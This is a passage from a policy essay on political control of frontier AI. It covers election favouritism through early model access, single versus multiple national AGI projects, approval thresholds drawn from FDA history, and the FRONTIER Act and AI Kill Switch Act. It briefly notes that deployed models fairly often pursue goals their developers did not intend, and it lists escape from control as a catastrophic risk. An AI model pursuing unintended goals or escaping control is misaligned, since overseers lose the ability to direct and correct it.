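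Secrecy weakens all of these checks. Voters can't punish favouritism they never hear about, and a judge can do little until somebody sues. Companies keep secrets too, but courts and regulators can demand their records, whereas a government can classify its own. The administration still hasn't published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and whatever the companies choose to disclose.

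The most direct threat to elections is that an administration could use early access to help its own party. In Conner's example, officials make one party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other's. Because the United States has treated election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, officials could give a friendly campaign access and claim to be protecting the election.

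How much this would help depends on what the model can do. For speeches and advertisements, a head start of a month or two would probably help little, because the other party could use public models that were nearly as good. A head start would matter more for hacking, because a party that learned of flaws in common software first could repair its own computers while its opponent's remained exposed. Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic emails in 2016, so this is a realistic danger for a campaign. A party willing to break the law could also use the flaws to attack its opponent, and an administration could have its intelligence agencies do so without adding any campaign to the list of partners.

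There is no evidence that any administration has done this. An administration would need the developer to cooperate or stay silent, and the developer's staff would know who had access. A company could also favour a party without any official's involvement, and executives at rival developers funded opposing sides in the 2026 midterms. But as long as several companies compete, a party that one company refused could go to another. If the government controlled access to all the best models and refused the opposition, the opposition could not get them elsewhere.

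### One national project or several?

Some people think the government should run frontier AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a joint venture with the leading companies rather than outright nationalisation. He argued that start-ups couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a secure lead would give America time to deal with safety. He also thought it reckless to let private chief executives command superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than the American state, which had a chain of command and checks that had lasted more than two centuries.

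In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems instead of keeping them. It would also be closer to the government, because the president's time is limited and officials can become more deeply involved in one project than in five.

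Rules could soften these effects, for instance by limiting the project to initial training and safety testing and letting many companies adapt and sell the results. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly sells them only because a policy requires it, and a powerful project could get the policy changed. Aschenbrenner's appeal to the constitution has the same weakness. The constitution's checks have lasted for two centuries in a country where presidents needed a great many people to carry out their orders, and AI might remove that need.

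The effect of a merger on the race with China is less clear. Merging the companies' compute could speed America up, and a bigger lead would let it slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. But a merged project might be bureaucratic, and China could respond by merging its own laboratories. A project meant to beat China would also be politically difficult to pause.

It is also unclear whether a single project would make theft of model weights less likely. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. Hadshar and Davidson think it would do more to protect weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them.

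### More developers, more chances of disaster

Those who favour fewer developers argue that each new AGI project is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the chances are independent. With *n* projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

For five projects, that comes to about 23%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were higher than that.

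Having several AI projects instead of one probably adds less risk than it would if their flaws were independent. Developers share many methods, so a flaw in one company's approach may well exist in the others', and five projects with the same flaw are not much riskier than one. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's models and want to look more responsible than their rivals. But it may also make every project riskier by giving each company a reason to rush.

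A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to faster ones. Amodei seemed to have this problem in mind in September 2026, when he urged the global industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A single project could decide to slow down on its own, while several would need an agreement or a law.

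Having more companies control capable AI also creates more opportunities for misuse, because a criminal needs only one careless company. But merging the Western developers would do little about models that are already public. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the frontier, so a Western merger would control only the newest abilities unless China cooperated.

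An international project could address that problem and stop any one head of state from controlling the resulting AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers the advantages and disadvantages. But if the project included China, governments that now limit each other's access to chips would have to share their most valuable technology.

### The premises that matter most

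Supporters of one project and supporters of several disagree mostly about what would happen, and less about what they want.

| Premise | If true, it favours |
|---|---|
| Only a government-run project could stop China from stealing the weights | One project |
| Ordinary regulation can stop companies from racing recklessly | Several projects |
| China would respond to a merger by speeding up | Several projects |
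| Losing control of AI is a much bigger danger than a coup | One project, if it would really slow down |
| A powerful project could escape the limits placed on it | Several projects |

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project. But that person would have to be confident that the project would use its monopoly to be careful, and a government racing against China might not be careful.

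They also reject the idea that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two developers. A leader might still get so far ahead through automated research that nobody could catch up. To prevent this, they suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit the lead while leaving several companies in place.

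The comparison between firms and governments depends most on whether the two act as rivals or partners, which the table leaves out. In 2026, they often acted as rivals, as in Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Neither side could do whatever it liked with the technology, and the public learned a good deal from the disputes.

A partnership between the government and an AI company would remove much of that protection. Officials could shield the company from competitors, as Andreessen says some promised to do, and the company could give them exclusive access in return. The president would then have the technical staff needed to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and the chief executive would have the backing of the army. Five companies might provide little more protection than one if they all needed the same administration's permission to sell their models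 and export their chips.

A government can also restrain itself if its parts are independent. California's attorney general supervises OpenAI's foundation, and a president can't dismiss him. At Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The founders' votes should protect that promise against shareholders, but they don't protect it against another letter from the Commerce Department.

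## What would an approval process need to avoid political control?

A good approval process can make it hard to pass off a political decision as a safety decision, though no process can stop a government from wanting to punish a company or help a friend. Officials would have to commit to a test before they see a model, explain in writing how the model failed it, and defend that explanation to someone the president can't dismiss. No bill before Congress requires all of this. The most detailed is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let a cabinet secretary take a model offline for up to 45 days before a court could hear most objections.

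### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can pass a dangerous model or block a safe one. Blocking is right only if

$$p \times H > B$$

where *p* is the probability of serious harm if the model goes on sale now, *H* is the cost of that harm, and *B* is the benefit the public loses by waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model's release by a month costs the public $2 billion and serious harm would cost $100 billion. If the delay would prevent the harm, the reviewer should wait when the probability of harm is above 2%, since 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. If another month of testing would catch only half of the dangerous flaws, the threshold doubles to 4%.

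The official might also have a political motive that matters as much to them as $1.5 billion of public benefit. If the developer has criticised the president, the official would block any model with a risk above 0.5%. If the developer's owner gives money to the president's party, the official would approve any model with a risk below 3.5%. The official would then block a critic's model with a 1% risk and approve a donor's model with a 3% risk, so the same motive would produce both kinds of mistake.

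Outsiders would struggle to prove political bias, because nobody can measure a model's risk to within a percentage point. An official who rejected a critic's model and approved a donor's would only need to claim that the critic's looked like a 2.5% risk and the donor's like 1.5%.

Even honest reviewers can be biased. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA is too cautious because newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed. Reviewers of AI could instead be too lenient, since an administration racing against China may fear a delay more than an accident.

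The best threshold also depends on the product. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how much risk regulators should accept that a useless drug will look effective in a trial. The usual limit is 2.5%. They put the best limit at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, but below 2.5% for prostate cancer. By the same reasoning, a reviewer of AI models should tolerate more risk from a model that can do something new and valuable than from one barely better than its rivals. But if the threshold moves with each model's estimated benefits, officials have a second number to manipulate. A fixed threshold will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, but outsiders can check whether officials applied it.

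### What drug approval achieved

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, recounts how a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937 killed more than 100 people. The company had tested it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe and gave the FDA 60 days to object. In 1962, after another drug caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required evidence that drugs worked.

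Requiring approval also led drug companies to learn more about their own products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that they did the research because they couldn't sell their drugs without it, and that the same pressure might make AI less opaque.

Regulators still approve some dangerous drugs. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market, and cited an American figure of 16 out of 548, or 2.9%.

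Careful review at the FDA was slow, taking an average of 33 months in 1991. After Congress introduced deadlines, the average fell to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Daniel Carpenter, who had earlier studied why big companies got faster approvals, then found with two colleagues that many approvals came just before the deadline, the Harvard Gazette reported in 2008. Of 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others, according to MM+M.

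Those percentages represent only about 20 drugs with problems. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and cause more trouble later, whatever the deadline. The study is still a reasonable warning for AI. A reviewer who reaches day 30 with unfinished tests has to guess, and adding staff would prevent that better than a stricter deadline.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved since 1980 had a special designation or used a faster approval route. An AI agency would probably face demands for a faster route too, and politicians could use it to favour their friends unless the entry criteria were public.

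### Where the comparison fails

An approved drug keeps the same ingredients it had in the trial, but an approved AI model can change. Its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer, and any of these may give it abilities that the reviewer never tested. The agency would be reviewing models constantly if every change needed approval, but without any further review, the approval would soon apply to a quite different model.

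Drug trials also count what happens to patients, whereas nobody can run a trial to see how often a model helps someone start an epidemic. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that there is no complete list of what a safe model must do, and that not every item has a reliable experiment to test it. It also says a company could evade approval by using a model internally without selling it.

The proposal therefore borrows more from aircraft certification than from drugs:

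1. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, the developer gets permission from the regulator, which checks its security and its forecast of the model's abilities.
2. During training, the regulator sets the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the company may release it, and monitoring continues.

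The second step could be a useful defence against political interference. An official who wanted to block a finished model would have to name a requirement it had failed, and couldn't invent one after seeing whose model it was. The requirements would need to be public, because a friendly regulator could otherwise privately agree on an easy list. The first step is riskier because it lets officials refuse before there is a model to test.

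AI also differs from drugs in that it can answer questions about politics. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that can create expressive content.

### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Cost in secrecy or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Deciding after the fact that a critic's model needs review | Attackers learn what worries officials, and developers can aim just below the line |
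| Fixed deadline | Stalling a model without ever refusing it | Reviewers may rush or leave tests unfinished |
| Written reasons | Blocking a model over a rumour or a grudge | Writing takes time, and some evidence must stay secret |
| Independent agency | A president ordering a particular result | Slower cooperation with intelligence agencies |
| Outside auditors | Officials misreporting a test | More people see secrets, and a second check takes longer |
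| Court review | Using a law for something it doesn't cover | Weeks or months, with classified evidence in front of a judge |
| Expiry dates | A temporary order becoming permanent | Officials must repeat their work to keep a dangerous model off the market |
| Ban on content conditions | Trading approval for friendlier political answers | Time spent arguing over which refusals concern safety |

A government can publish a threshold without revealing the test behind it. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have for decades stated the length of the encryption keys they cover, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The unpublished August framework could work the same way, with public categories of hacking ability and secret test questions.

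De Mooy's proposal would also allow a model's release by default when the deadline passes, unless officials name a legal power to restrict it and explain why. This would stop officials from blocking a model simply by never replying. But a president who wanted no review could also exert political control by leaving the agency too short of staff to meet its deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a framework that requires testing, gives officials no power to block a model, and allows release once the deadline passes. Such a rule has force only if the testing centre can keep up with every release. Guaranteed funding for the tests would help, as would a single short extension that officials had to justify in writing.

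Outside auditors may favour whoever pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June executive order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from developers. But these centres take money from the Defense Department, which has been fighting Anthropic in court. Private auditors paid by a developer could be biased in the developer's favour. Using one auditor of each kind would cost more, but the two would be less likely to share a bias.

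A ban on content conditions is easy to justify but hard to word, because it would have to forbid an official from asking for kinder answers about the president, yet allow the same official to ask that a model refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. A law could do this by listing the dangers a reviewer may consider and excluding everything else. It would also have to cover phone calls, since an official can make a request without writing it into the approval. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act addressed this kind of informal official pressure, known as "jawboning", only by ordering a study of it, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

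### The FRONTIER Act's power to block

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have given CAISI, the government's testing centre, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and that bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

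The bill does not generally require approval before a model is released. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company uses it only internally. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through weapons, certain crimes the AI commits without human oversight, or an escape from control. Information that is already public doesn't count. An unwelcome answer about the president could not meet this definition, so the bill comes close to banning conditions on what a model says, though it doesn't mention them.

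An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The secretary must tell Congress within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The burden of proof is on the secretary.
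4. A final order needs written findings, which the secretary publishes with redactions. It expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes new findings based on current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in federal court in Washington.

This is a great improvement on the letter that shut down Fable 5, which gave no details and no end date. Its weak point is the provisional order, which courts could not review until the secretary issued a final one, except for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company's claim that the secretary was punishing it for its speech might not fit that exception. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end without any judge considering whether it was justified.

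The commerce secretary is also the wrong person to hold this power if the aim is independence. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, and the hearing takes place before the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses. The under secretary for AI security, who would run the rest of the system, is consulted but can't block an order. An order can also apply to particular groups of people, so the secretary could decide who keeps access to a model.

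Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still use export controls against chatbots on a different ground, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, which the June letter cited. Unless Congress widens the clause to cover any restriction on access to a model, a future secretary may be able to avoid Section 8 by describing the danger differently.

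The bill also applies the cost-benefit test unevenly. It defines acceptable risk as risk outweighed by a model's expected benefits, which is close to the formula above. Outside assessors must use that definition, but the secretary's emergency test doesn't mention benefits. That makes sense for a disaster expected tomorrow, but "imminent" means only "present or impending", and a determined official could interpret that very broadly.

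### The Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day. It would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year in revenue from a costly AI system to be able to shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

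An official who must wait for an incident can't act on a prediction alone, which should limit political abuse. But the definition of an incident is loose. It includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system outside a test pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Models do this in small ways fairly often, so an official who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find a reason. The action must be proportionate to the incident, but the official judges what is proportionate.

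The bill has fewer safeguards than the FRONTIER Act once an order exists. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer in five days, the request fails. This reverses De Mooy's default and lets officials refuse without giving a reason. The company can go to a federal appeals court immediately, which is better than the wait under the FRONTIER Act, but the order has no expiry date.

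### Designs without a decision on each release

Many of these problems come from giving an official a decision to make just as a company is ready to launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid this by regulating the developer as a whole, as American law does with banks and insurers. A regulator might check how a company protects its secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders, as well as how a particular model behaves. A threshold based on total research spending is also hard to adjust secretly for one company. But Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify how strict the rules should be, so their approach could still include a power to block launches. A supervisor who visits all year also has many chances to harass a company the government dislikes, and outsiders would be less likely to notice a string of hostile inspections than a cancelled launch.

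The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling its catastrophic risks, and recommend corrections. It couldn't block a model, but would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

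Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed this model, argues that competing assessors can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that they would be accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill would make them only partly accountable. An assessor could lose its licence if the models it checked turned out to be unsafe, but victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Competition could also reward leniency, since developers choose their assessors. The government keeps some influence through the licences. An administration that disliked a clean report on a hostile company could look for a reason to revoke the assessor's licence, though it would have to find one of the faults listed in the rules.

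Disclosure laws give politicians the least to bargain with. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. Because releases don't need approval, a governor can't hold one up to extract a favour, but also can't stop a company from selling a dangerous model if it has published an honest report on it.

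The AI Now Institute argues that rich technology companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. Companies that break the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a quarter would cost at most $92 million, or about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Disclosure is therefore more useful as a check on officials and companies than as a way to stop a release. If a company has already published its test results, a secretary who claims the model is too dangerous has to address those results.

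As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, though state attorneys general could request many of the reports. This would save companies from following several different laws. It would also remove a source of information that doesn't depend on the federal government.

### The case against any power to block

The Cato Institute would reject approval even with good procedures, because it expects a reviewing agency to become captured or politicised and to punish companies the government dislikes. Yet its scholars consider the present informal arrangement worse than a formal licence, because a statute at least requires reasons, some chance of appeal and supervision by Congress. They want Congress to write a narrow system for significant risks.

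Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* focuses on *B*, the benefit lost by waiting. Delaying an AI model could slow progress throughout the economy, including in medicine and in finding software flaws, whereas delaying a medicine harms people with one disease.

The objection about delay is right in principle but easy to exaggerate. While a new model waits for approval, people can still use the old one and its competitors, so they lose only the new model's advantage over those, and only until it is released. That loss is small when a slightly better chatbot is delayed by two weeks, but it could be large if the first model able to design a new class of antibiotics is delayed by a year. Delay is therefore a strong objection to long reviews of every model, but a much weaker one to a power to briefly stop a few.

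Even without an approval power, officials would still be tempted to control AI through other laws. In June, when they had no AI law to use, they used an export law. To prevent this, opponents of approval would need something like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, but with no exception for emergencies. Few politicians would vote for that after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

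Some critics want to go much further than approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new Department of AI is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the proposal would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A pause that applied to everyone would leave less room for favouritism, but the president would have a good deal of control over when it ended, since the department couldn't finish its rules without staff.

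### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Lieu to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

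It may still be hard to pass a bill. Democrats need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws, and that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

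Requirements for independent audits and incident reports look more likely to pass than a licence requirement, because they already have supporters in both parties and among the large developers. A ban on content conditions might also attract Republicans, since the White House asked Congress to prevent censorship in its March legislative proposals. Democrats have an immediate reason to want strict limits on any power to block, because if that power became law before 2029, the first secretary to use it would probably work for Trump.
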